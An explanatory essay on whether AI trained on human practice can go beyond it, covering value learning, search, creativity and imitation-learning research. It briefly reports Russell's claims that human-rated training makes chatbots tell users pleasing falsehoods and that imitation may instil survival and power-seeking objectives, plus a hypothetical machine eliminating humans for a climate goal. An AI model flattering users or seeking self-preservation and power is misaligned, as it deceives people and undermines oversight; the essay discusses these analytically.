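# Can an AI that learns from people solve problems people have not solved?

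## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Value learning is artificial intelligence (AI) research on machines that infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that the machines can act on it. It is an alternative to writing a machine's goal by hand. Suppose a machine has studied everything doctors do, including every consultation, prescription, operation and case note, and a hospital gives it a patient with a disease that no doctor can cure. The record contains no cure, because nobody has ever carried one out. The question is whether the machine could still find one, and whether it would have to be creative to do so.

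The doctors are the machine's demonstrators, the people whose behaviour it learns from. Their records are part of human practice, which here means all the records of what people have done, written and chosen that a system can learn from. The same doubt arises outside medicine, for example with an unproved theorem or a material that nobody has made.

### Three ways to learn from people

The simplest way to learn from people is to copy them. In imitation learning, engineers train a system to do what a person would do in the same situation. The usual method is supervised learning. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in *If We Succeed* (2022), an algorithm receives labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. In the hospital, the examples are patients and the labels are what the doctors did for them. For a new patient, the machine outputs the treatment a doctor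 would most probably have chosen, which for the incurable patient is presumably palliative care.

Another design infers the goal that explains people's behaviour. Its main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns by trial, with behaviour that earns a higher score becoming more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and works out a reward function that would account for it. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Russell from the later 2010s, gives the example of a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The method relies on a goal often being much shorter to state than the behaviour that serves it. In backgammon, the reward function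 is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, while the value of a position during the game depends on every roll of the dice still to come. In the hospital, the machine would infer that doctors are trying to keep patients alive and out of pain. That goal also applies to the incurable patient, although no known treatment achieves it.

People can also judge results that they could not have produced themselves, and a machine can learn from those judgements. Designers collect ratings or comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a function that scores outcomes or answers by how much people would want them. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of a book by Russell, describes a pure version of this idea, the approval-directed agent. An agent called Arthur estimates how a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes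 the action with the highest estimate. One reader of the review replied that Arthur would also have to learn what counts as considering something at length, which is hard to learn.

An evaluator is anything that judges candidate ideas, such as a person, a reward model, an experiment, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. It can judge an idea before or after someone tries it. A doctor who rates a treatment plan for the incurable patient in advance can use only medical knowledge, while one who examines the patient a year later can also use the result of the treatment.

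Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, combine copying with learning from judgements. In pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text, so that it continues a passage much as a human writer would. They then train it by reinforcement, in which the model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. When the scores come from people, or from a reward model fitted to people's judgements, they measure approval rather than truth. Russell complained in *TI pioneer*, an Estonian-language interview with ERR Novaator, that this stage has trained chatbots to please their users with the answers they expect, even where those answers are false.

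### Russell's proposal

Russell wants to rebuild AI around value learning. This would replace what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. People can seldom state an objective completely. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports his example of an order to cure cancer. The person who gives the order can forbid the bad methods they think of, but a machine more intelligent than that person may find others.

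Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists the three principles that Russell proposed to replace the fixed objective in his book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which Russell defines broadly to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, artefacts and social structures.

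The formal version is the assistance game, which in its simplest form has two players, a human and a robot. The human acts on a reward function that the robot does not know, and the robot receives the same reward. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have and revises those probabilities as they interact.

The uncertainty changes what the machine does. In the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell imagined a machine told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, which it could do by getting rid of the human race. If the machine is certain that this is its only objective, it has no reason to spare people, but if it gives some probability to people wanting to stay alive, it has a reason to ask permission first and to let people switch it off.

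Russell uses the word "preferences" rather than "values", because "values" suggests that he means to install a moral code. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him explaining that he means the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell wants the machine to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

Russell (2017), in the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, argued that learning someone's preferences does not mean copying what that person does, so a machine that learns from human conduct need not pick up human vices. A passport official may take bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. A machine with a correct account of those motives would help with the schooling and take no bribes. The coffee example is a milder case, since nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. Russell also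 wrote in Scientific American that some people are simply evil, and that machines should neither help nor emulate them.

To separate preference from conduct, a machine needs a model of how people fall short of their own aims. A losing chess player has made a move that lost the game, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer that the player wanted to lose. The preferences the machine infers can be no more accurate than its model of human error. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* is sceptical of the scheme for this reason, since several components must each be accurate enough for it to work, and considers approval-direction more tolerant of error.

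Behaviour also does not reveal all of people's preferences. Nobody has ever changed the colour of the sky, as Russell remarked in the Preposterous Universe interview, so there is no record of how people would react. People can also be unsure of their own preferences. Russell had never smelt a durian, a fruit that some people adore and others cannot bear, so he did not know whether he would like it. This gap hardly matters for a cure, because almost everyone wants the patient to recover, but it matters more for inventions that would change how people live.

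Russell says most of the industry has not followed his plan. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said that around 2020 the field "started just imitating human beings", and that the likely result is systems with human objectives such as staying alive and gaining power. An argument about the limits of imitation is therefore directly relevant to language models that have only been pretrained. Extending it to a machine built on Russell's principles would require a further argument.

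### What counts as creative

People use the word "creativity" in different ways and can misunderstand each other as a result. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), defined it as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. Each condition rules something out. A random string of chemical symbols may be new, but it is almost certainly worthless as a drug. Another tablet of aspirin is valuable but not new. A small adjustment to a dose can be new and valuable without surprising anyone.

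As Boden pointed out in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, an idea may be new only to the mind that has it, or new in the whole of history. New Art Examiner's *Creativity & Art* explains that the first sense is more relevant to understanding how creative surprise comes about. For machines, the two senses become "new to the system" and "new to the world". A machine that worked out the germ theory of disease from records with every mention of germs removed would have an idea new to the system, but medicine would gain nothing from it, and an incurable patient needs an idea new to the world. Showing that an idea is new to the world requires searching what people have already published, while showing that it is new to the system requires knowing what was in the training data.

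*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguished three forms of creativity: combinational, exploratory and transformational. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The composer David Cope wrote a program that assembled new chorales from short overlapping fragments of Bach's, and a doctor who tries two old drugs together does something similar. Exploratory creativity searches the possibilities that a settled set of rules allows. Harold Cohen's painting program AARON never produced the same picture twice, but it always used a fixed palette of 800 colours and could not alter its own rules. A chemist who tests one variant after another of a known class of compound is also exploring.

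Transformational creativity changes the space of possible ideas to include ones that the old rules excluded. Germ theory is a fair example. While physicians blamed epidemics on bad air, searching among remedies for bad air would not have led them to an antibiotic. Nobody knows in advance which form of creativity a cure for a currently incurable disease will require. The cure might be a combination of two existing drugs, or it might depend on a concept that biology does not yet have.

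Boden regarded creativity as an aspect of normal human intelligence and held that AI can model all three forms, in some cases with impressive results. She thought the question of whether a computer could "really" be creative was philosophical and had no clear answer. A patient can leave that question open, because the answer doesn't affect whether a drug proposed by a computer works.

### The sceptical argument

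A sceptic can put the case against the medical machine as follows:

1. The system learns only from human practice.
2. What a system learns from human practice contains only human practice.
3. Solving problems in general requires some ideas that lie outside human practice.
4. Therefore the system has a ceiling: there are problems it cannot solve, however much of the record it studies.

The conclusion follows only if "human practice" has the same meaning throughout the argument. On a narrow reading, it means the particular acts and statements in the record. The third premise is then easy to accept, because a cure that nobody has tried is not in the record. But the second premise becomes a very strong claim, since it would mean that a system could not write even one sentence that nobody had written before. On a wide reading, human practice includes everything that someone could build or deduce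 from the record. This makes the second premise much easier to believe and the third much harder, because the cure may be deducible from the record even though nobody has deduced it yet. A sceptic who uses the wide reading for the second premise and the narrow reading for the third does not have a valid argument.

Russell lends the sceptic some support in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that AI had no practical methods for inventing useful new concepts such as "electron". But he was describing the methods of the 2010s, and he presented the gap as work for researchers to do. In 2022 he wrote that there is no fundamental obstacle to the advances that general-purpose AI would need.

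Each step of the argument is open to challenge. One premise is that general problem solving needs ideas from outside human practice. This would be false if a machine could solve problems in general without being creative. The premise would also be much weaker if invention were only recombination, which means making something new from existing ideas or parts.

One premise is that a system that learns from human practice can only reproduce that practice. This is in question wherever an imitator might do better than the people it learned from. The premise must be tested differently for a machine that learns what people value, because a goal can apply to cases in which nobody has yet reached it. Another premise is that the system learns only from human practice. Whether that is true depends on how engineers build the system, and so on what they must add to imitation before it can discover things.

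The discoveries that people credit to AI systems bear on the first two premises together. If a system has produced an idea that truly lay outside human practice, then either it also learned from something else or practice contained more than the sceptic allowed. We cannot tell which from the discovery alone. Even if every premise holds, the ceiling might be high. How high depends on how much people stand to gain from using what they already know more widely. Russell estimates that this would raise world output almost tenfold.

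## Could a machine solve problems in general without being creative?

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to write a program that could solve many kinds of problem by one fixed method. They had already written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic. Newell and Simon (1958) presented its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. According to KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS*, they designed it to test whether a single reusable architecture could describe problem solving in general, not just theorem proving.

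### The General Problem Solver

GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation did not yet apply, making it apply became a subgoal, which the program treated in the same way.

The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a run of the program on a small logic puzzle. P, Q and R stand for any three statements. The program must turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using only permitted rewriting rules.

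1. R is on the left in the starting expression and on the right in the goal. A rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" removes this difference and gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The left-hand parts still differ, because one contains "if … then" and the other contains "or". GPS tries a rule that applies to "or", but to use it the program would first have to turn the "if … then" into an "or". That is no easier than the problem it already has, so it drops the attempt.
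3. Another rule rewrites "if A then B" as "not A or B". Here A is "not P", and "not not P" is simply P, so the result is "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is now wrong. Swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R", which is the goal.

The run takes sixteen numbered goals and subgoals, including the one that GPS rejects.

GPS could do this because its programmers had already put the puzzle into symbols, listed the permitted rules and specified which rules affect which differences. Few problems outside logic and games come in that form. To help the hospital's incurable patient, GPS would need a list of treatments and their effects. No treatment on the list would reduce the difference between the patient's condition and health, and GPS could not add new ones.

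The program failed on large problems for another reason. If ten rules apply at every step and the solution takes twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. Comparing the current state with the goal avoids most of them only if each correct step makes the state look more like the goal, and correct steps often don't. Someone who has completed one side of a Rubik's cube has to break it up temporarily to finish the rest. A program that always prefers the move that looks like progress will tend to get stuck there.

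### Creative thinking as a kind of problem solving

The three men did not think that creativity was the missing ingredient. In a report for the RAND Corporation, Newell and Simon (1959), in *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, written with Shaw, proposed that creative thinking is a special kind of problem solving. They called problem solving creative to the extent that it met one or more of these conditions:

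- The product is new and valuable, either for the thinker or for the thinker's culture.
- The thinking is unconventional, in that it requires people to change or reject ideas they had accepted.
- It takes strong motivation and persistence, over a long time or at high intensity.
- The problem was vague at the start, so that part of the task was to formulate it.

Boden's definition covers roughly the first two conditions. The others concern how the thinker reached the result. Persistence is easy for a computer, as the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan pointed out. But GPS could not meet the condition about vague problems, because it could not start until somebody had formulated the problem for it.

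If Newell, Shaw and Simon were right, creative and ordinary problem solving differ only in degree. Buchanan (2008), in *An AI Model of Creativity*, agreed that no sharp boundary separates the searches behind the two. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. By his figures, a human player considers about 200 combinations of moves, while Deep Blue considered about 200 million. One of its moves startled Kasparov, who thought it uncharacteristic of a computer and believed it cost him the match. Deep Blue found the move by calculating and scoring more positions than a person could.

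### Trying everything

An exhaustive search can solve a problem without insight if it generates every candidate solution and has a reliable way to test each one. Buchanan describes a chemistry program called Dendral whose generator could in principle produce every possible molecular structure, without repeats, for comparison with laboratory data. There were far too many structures to go through, so its designers used constraints from the data to limit which ones the program generated. A generator of molecules also cannot produce chess moves or proofs, and Buchanan wrote that each kind of problem still required its own generator.

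The computer scientist Leonid Levin had removed that restriction in 1973. His universal search goes through computer programs. Since a program can output a proof, a molecule or a plan, a single generator covers every problem whose solution a computer could write down. The user supplies only a way of checking answers.

Levin's search runs programs in rounds, because some programs never stop and would block the rest if they were tried one at a time. In round k, a program that is l bits long runs for 2^(k−l) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones, and the search checks anything they output. Suppose the solution is a 3-bit program that needs 8 steps, including the check. It gets 8 steps in round 6, because 2^(6−3) = 8. Provided that no program's code is the beginning of another's, round k takes at most 2^k steps, so the six rounds take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps.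 In general, the search finds a program of length l and running time t within a small multiple of 2^l × t steps.

In principle, if some program can produce a solution to a checkable problem, universal search will find it without using anything learned from people or any creative ability.

In practice, the factor 2^l makes the search far too slow. If a solution is 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and running and checking it takes a single step, the search needs about 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would take about 40,000 years. If the solution were ten bits longer, the search would take about 41 million years.

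Guidance changes these figures as much as length does. One bit of guidance is information that halves the search. In Buchanan's example, a program that looks for patterns among n terms has 2^n combinations to consider, but only 2^(n−1) if it knows that two of the terms are synonyms. Sixty bits of guidance halve the search sixty times, so the 100-bit solution needs about 2^40, or 1.1 × 10^12, steps, and the same computer finds it in about a microsecond.

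Human practice can supply guidance of this kind. Almost all strings of 100 bits are gibberish, but a system that has learned from what people write can give the few plausible ones higher probabilities, and the search can divide its time among the candidates in proportion. Unguided search in effect gives a 100-bit program a probability of 2^−100. Guidance that raises this to 2^−40 contributes 60 bits of information. Engineers have built systems that combine learned guidance with search in this way.

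The same arithmetic shows that a guide based on people's habits can slow the search. If those habits make the right answer look so improbable that the guide gives it a probability of 2^−160, the search takes 2^60 times longer than with no guide, or about 5 × 10^22 years. Experts do sometimes dismiss ideas that later succeed. Buchanan quotes Einstein as saying that there was "not the slightest indication" that people would ever obtain nuclear energy.

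Splitting the time equally between guided and unguided search partly solves this problem. A good guide then finds the answer in two microseconds instead of one, and a bad guide at most doubles the unguided time, to 80,000 years. So a search guided by human practice has no absolute limit on what it can find, as long as it gives every candidate some share of the time. But 80,000 years is too long to help a patient, so solutions that human practice makes very unlikely are still effectively out of reach.

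The assumption that checking a candidate takes one step was also generous. It is nearly right for some mathematical problems, where a computer can verify an answer quickly, but far from right for medicine. If 60 bits of guidance left 1.1 trillion candidate drugs and each needed a trial on one patient, the search would require more than a hundred trials for every person alive. Reducing that to about a thousand trials would require guidance that supplied 90 of the 100 bits.

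Whether universal search counts as creative depends on whether the word describes ideas or the process that produces them. Boden's definition applies it to ideas, and a cure found by enumeration would meet that definition because it would be new, surprising and valuable. Hardly anyone would call the enumeration itself creative. The sceptic can therefore still say that solving problems in general requires ideas from outside human practice, but universal search shows that a machine can reach such ideas without creative thinking, given enough time and a way to check candidate solutions.

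### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, thinks that a procedure of this kind leaves out what makes an intelligence general. He is confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities, is possible, since the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object, including a brain. But in the abridged essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished, he wrote that the field had made no progress in sixty years, and he blamed bad philosophy.

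Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at an explanation, look for faults in it, and replace it with a better guess. Observations help them reject guesses but do not supply new ones. On this view, the ability to create new explanations is what makes someone a person. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch added that Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can only choose among or fine-tune guesses that somebody has already made.

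In Deutsch's view, even copying complex behaviour requires creativity. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it has to guess what each action is for, or the copy will fail when the wood is a different shape. Deutsch thinks early humans used their creativity almost entirely in this way, to preserve what their elders knew, and that this is why they invented very little for hundreds of thousands of years. If he is right, a machine that could truly imitate people would already have the ability that the sceptic says it lacks.

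In *Creative blocks*, the full version of the 2012 essay, he wrote that this ability "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of programs can. Someone who orders a temperature converter can state which output should follow each input, but someone who orders a program to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, cannot list the acceptable explanations. Anyone who could list them would already have done the creative work, so the program's output would not be new.

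Deutsch objects to fixed goals on similar grounds. He says every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the program more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could play chess too, but it could also choose to lose, play the most interesting continuation, or invent a different game. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarised one of his talks as arguing that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Deutsch accepts that seeking understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but says "there is no predetermined objective of this search". In his view, objectives are ideas too, and a thinker revises them along the way. He concludes that anyone who wants to build an AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

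### How far search answers him

The specification argument fails for problems whose solutions can be checked reliably. A proof checker contains no list of acceptable proofs, yet it will accept a valid proof that nobody has written before. Whoever specifies the problem needs to know what would count as a solution, which is much less than knowing the solution.

For dark matter the reply is weaker, because there is no complete check. A computer can test whether a proposed theory fits the existing observations, but many theories will fit them, including some that explain nothing. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, illustrates this with general relativity. Einstein's theory accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, with nothing adjusted to make it fit. Physicists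 still wanted it to predict something new, and in 1919 observers of an eclipse tested its prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight. A candidate theory must also be tested against data that nobody has yet collected, and more computing does not collect them, but this limits human theorists just as much as machines.

In his argument about fixed goals, Deutsch conflates fixing a program's goal with limiting the options it considers. The designer of a chess program does both, by setting the goal and narrowing the range of moves that the program considers. Universal search has a fixed goal but excludes no program. It therefore meets Deutsch's own requirement that "the whole space of ideas must be open", although it cannot conclude that it is working on the wrong problem.

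Some programs do revise part of their own framework. Buchanan proposed that when a program finds no good solution, a second search should change the program's assumptions, add features to its description of the problem, or let quantities take values it had ruled out. He compared this to how Riemann arrived at a new geometry by denying that parallel lines never meet. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned both how to score positions and which features of a position to score. But Samuel judged the choice of features by whether it helped the program win, so the final goal remained the one he had set.

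Evolution also poses a problem for Deutsch's view. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who choose their own aims, some of whom decide to have no children. So a fixed criterion in the process that builds a mind need not become a fixed goal of that mind. Deutsch objects to evolving an AGI from simpler programs because he thinks it would cause vast suffering and might end in a static culture, but he does not claim it is impossible.

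The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied more bluntly to the 2012 essay that the delay had "nothing to do with Popperian philosophy". ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) quotes these words but attributes them to Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel blamed practical obstacles, starting with weak hardware. Engineers have since trained language models that handle a very wide range of tasks, using far more computing power but no new epistemology, which supports Goertzel's view more than Deutsch's. Deutsch can still deny that these models create explanations, and in 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him what would change his mind.

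### The quantum gravity test

The exchange took place on 24 September 2025 at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, drawing on a Business Insider report, says that Altman had named a book by Deutsch as his favourite, and that his host surprised him by bringing Deutsch in by video from Oxford.

Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of fitting gravity into quantum theory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* … quotes him as supposing that the model could also tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that", although its answer still looked like ordinary language model output. He asked whether that would be enough. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports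 the reply: "I think it would, yes."

Windows Central objected that a model might solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That would be a flaw in a test of breadth, but the physicist David Deutsch was not asking for breadth. In remarks quoted in The Decoder, he said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. So for him the reason for taking up the problem matters as much as the solution.

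That part of the test is hard to apply. If an engineer asks a model to solve quantum gravity, the engineer has chosen the problem. If the model chooses quantum gravity itself, that is still weak evidence of independence, because physicists have for decades called it the great open problem of their field, and a model that copied their priorities would choose it too. A language model can also write a convincing account of its motives whether or not those motives affected its choice. The evidence would be stronger if a model worked on a question nobody had asked and physicists then found they needed the answer.

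### Who poses the problem

Machines can now solve many hard physics problems that people pose. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test organised by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. Raju and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished findings, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each problem would take a leading specialist about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60 per cent of the problems. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent.

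This is good evidence that a system trained largely on human practice can solve problems whose solutions are not in the published record. It doesn't show whether such a system can choose problems, because physicists wrote every question and knew every answer. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article on AI and scientific discovery, quotes an essay by Giorgos Evangelopoulos. He writes that AI systems are impressive at finding the needle once somebody else has built the hay barn and told them where to look, but that people still have to decide which barns are worth building.

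A program can make up its own problems. In *POWERPLAY* (2011), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an algorithm that searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the program's problem solver. It accepts a pair only if the old solver could not do the new task and the changed solver provably can do both it and all the earlier tasks. Like Levin's search, it tries candidates in order of how much computation they require, so it tends to find the simplest task it cannot yet do. By repeating this process, the program keeps learning to do new tasks without anyone supplying them.

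So a mechanical procedure can pose problems. Posing problems worth solving is harder to mechanise, because *POWERPLAY* requires only that a task be new to the solver and within its reach. A task that interests nobody can meet that requirement as well as one that would relieve somebody's pain.

This gap is narrower for the incurable patient than Deutsch's argument suggests. The hospital has already posed the problem, and it can test a proposed cure by seeing whether the patient recovers, though this is slow and expensive. Finding a cure may well require reformulating the problem, as medicine did when it stopped looking for remedies against bad air and started looking for microbes. A search can include such reformulations among its candidates without changing its final goal, since a physician who believed in bad air could still tell whether a patient had got better.

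## Can a system that imitates people do better than the people it imitates?

In imitation learning, engineers train a system to predict its demonstrators' choices, whether or not those choices worked. If such a system became a better doctor than any doctor in its records, the improvement could not have come from feedback about its patients.

### How small errors accumulate

Early work on imitation gave reasons to expect a system to do worse than the people it imitates. Supervised learning normally assumes that the cases a system meets in use resemble the ones it trained on. A program that labels photographs can meet this assumption, because its answer for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. But when a machine trained on doctors' records treats a patient, each treatment changes the patient's condition. One wrong dose may put the patient in a state that no competent doctor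 would have allowed. The records then contain no similar case, so the machine is more likely to err again.

Suppose the machine has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from an error. Over 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 4.9 steps off course, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. Over 200 steps, the average is about 19, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of steps spent off course.

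Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied this problem in 2010. With Geoffrey Gordon, they then proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The half-trained learner acts, engineers record the situations it reaches, and the demonstrator specifies what to do in each. The demonstrator and the learner share control while collecting these situations, and each new version of the learner trains on everything collected so far, as *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a person as the demonstrator, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The method would be hard to use in a hospital because it relies on letting a half-trained system make mistakes.

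Later work showed that the damage need not grow with the length of the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analysed plain imitation with one change to the training penalty. Instead of counting the learner's wrong choices, the penalty depends on how little probability the learner gave to what the demonstrator actually did. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, this gives the guarantee

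D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here D measures the distance between the learner's whole courses of action and the demonstrator's, n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner can choose from, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the task, but length can still affect it if longer tasks require a larger choice of strategies, which increases |Π|. The guarantee also requires that the learner be able to carry out the demonstrator's strategy.

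### When the closest copy is the worst one

Often the learner can't do what the demonstrator does. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, shows what can then go wrong. The essay discusses whether a machine that copies its user would be safe.

A person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but only slowly, in about 10 seconds. It can also let the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does.

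The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a robot that does so never matches the person. A robot that knocks the pile over every time matches the person in 5% of trials, which is the best it can do. The standard measure of the distance between two patterns of behaviour, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the same answer. For each thing the robot might do, one takes the logarithm of the robot's probability of doing it divided by the person's, and then averages these logarithms over what the robot does:

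- If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0.
- If the robot ever succeeds slowly, the calculation divides by the person's probability of doing so, which is zero, and the divergence is infinite.

The closest imitation is therefore to fail every time, although everyone involved wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

The result depends on the measure. Next-word training uses the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over what the person does. This divergence is infinite for every possible robot, because none of them ever stacks the blocks quickly, as the person does, so it favours neither failure nor slow success. Leaving speed out of the record would help more. The closest copy would then stack the blocks in 95% of trials, but it would still knock them over on purpose in the other 5%.

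Christiano concluded that engineers would probably have to fall back on having the robot maximise something, such as the result the person seems to want or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. Both require information that a list of the person's actions does not contain.

In current systems, too, a model that copies closely does not necessarily perform well. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) examined language models that learn to operate a computer from recordings of other models doing so. How closely a student model copied its teacher was a poor predictor of how well it later performed. The paper's explanation is that a teacher that is hard to copy has something new to teach. This can't be true of every such teacher, since one that typed at random would also be hard to copy.

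For tasks that people do badly, such as operating a robot arm by remote control, Christiano separately suggested recording a person who has help from an AI. One system would handle basic movements, the person would use it to do the whole task, and a second system would learn from the recordings. The demonstrator is then the person and the AI together, so the second system could do better than the person alone without surpassing its demonstrator. Engineers could repeat the process, with each new system helping the person make the next set of recordings. But every round depends on the person, rather than on imitation, to find a way to do more with the new help.

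### Averaging out mistakes

An imitator can surpass its demonstrators more directly if there are many of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for cases in which a system trained only to imitate scores higher than its best demonstrator. They first proved that this cannot happen if every demonstrator handles the same kinds of case and the system makes each choice exactly as often as the demonstrators do as a group. The system's average score is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's.

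The result changes if the system always makes the most common choice, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the demonstrators. A setting called temperature controls how often a model makes that choice. At temperature 1, it picks each option with the probability it predicts for that option, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the advisers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than one adviser. Voting can also make the answers worse. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority is right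 about 35% of the time.

An AI can outperform the person it imitates even if it learns from only that person. Zhang and colleagues proved that if an expert knows the right choice but sometimes picks at random, a model that imitates the expert will do better than the expert when sampled at low temperature, which makes it favor its most likely choices. For example, an AI that imitated one tired doctor could avoid the mistakes that came from tiredness.

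Researchers tested the idea on chess, using games from the website Lichess, where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained separate small models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

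At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 450 above an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the available points. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game, presumably ones where many players blunder but do not all make the same blunder. Averaged over all positions, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points.

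The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote removes fewer of them. In positions common enough to compare, the moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. However, the two successful models reached only about 1500, so the third may have failed because a small model that is not given the board position does not play much better than that.

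*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tested the effect outside chess by having simulated experts write about a world of fictional people and places. In one test, each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1. A vote among such poor experts can succeed because about 20 of them give the right answer to each question, while the other 80 are spread across many different wrong answers.

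Real experts share textbooks and teachers, so their errors are much less independent. Language models' errors may be even less so. Neuroscience News reported that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different language models' answers to creative tasks are more alike than different people's answers. Asking five models is therefore less useful than asking five people of the same ability.

A vote also removes good ideas that are rare. If one doctor in a hundred has found a treatment that works and the other 99 prescribe the usual one, a low-temperature copy will prescribe the usual one every time. To find the exceptional doctor, a system needs a way to tell who is right. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds a model that scores demonstrations and estimates each demonstrator's expertise. In the paper's hardest test, six demonstrators made the best choice about 10% of the time on average,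 and the experimenters set one of the method's parameters to match that average. A hospital would not know the corresponding figure for its doctors.

Zhang and colleagues warned that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. A machine that imitated doctors in this way would make fewer errors than any of them, but it would still recommend palliative care for the incurable patient.

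### Choosing and combining experts

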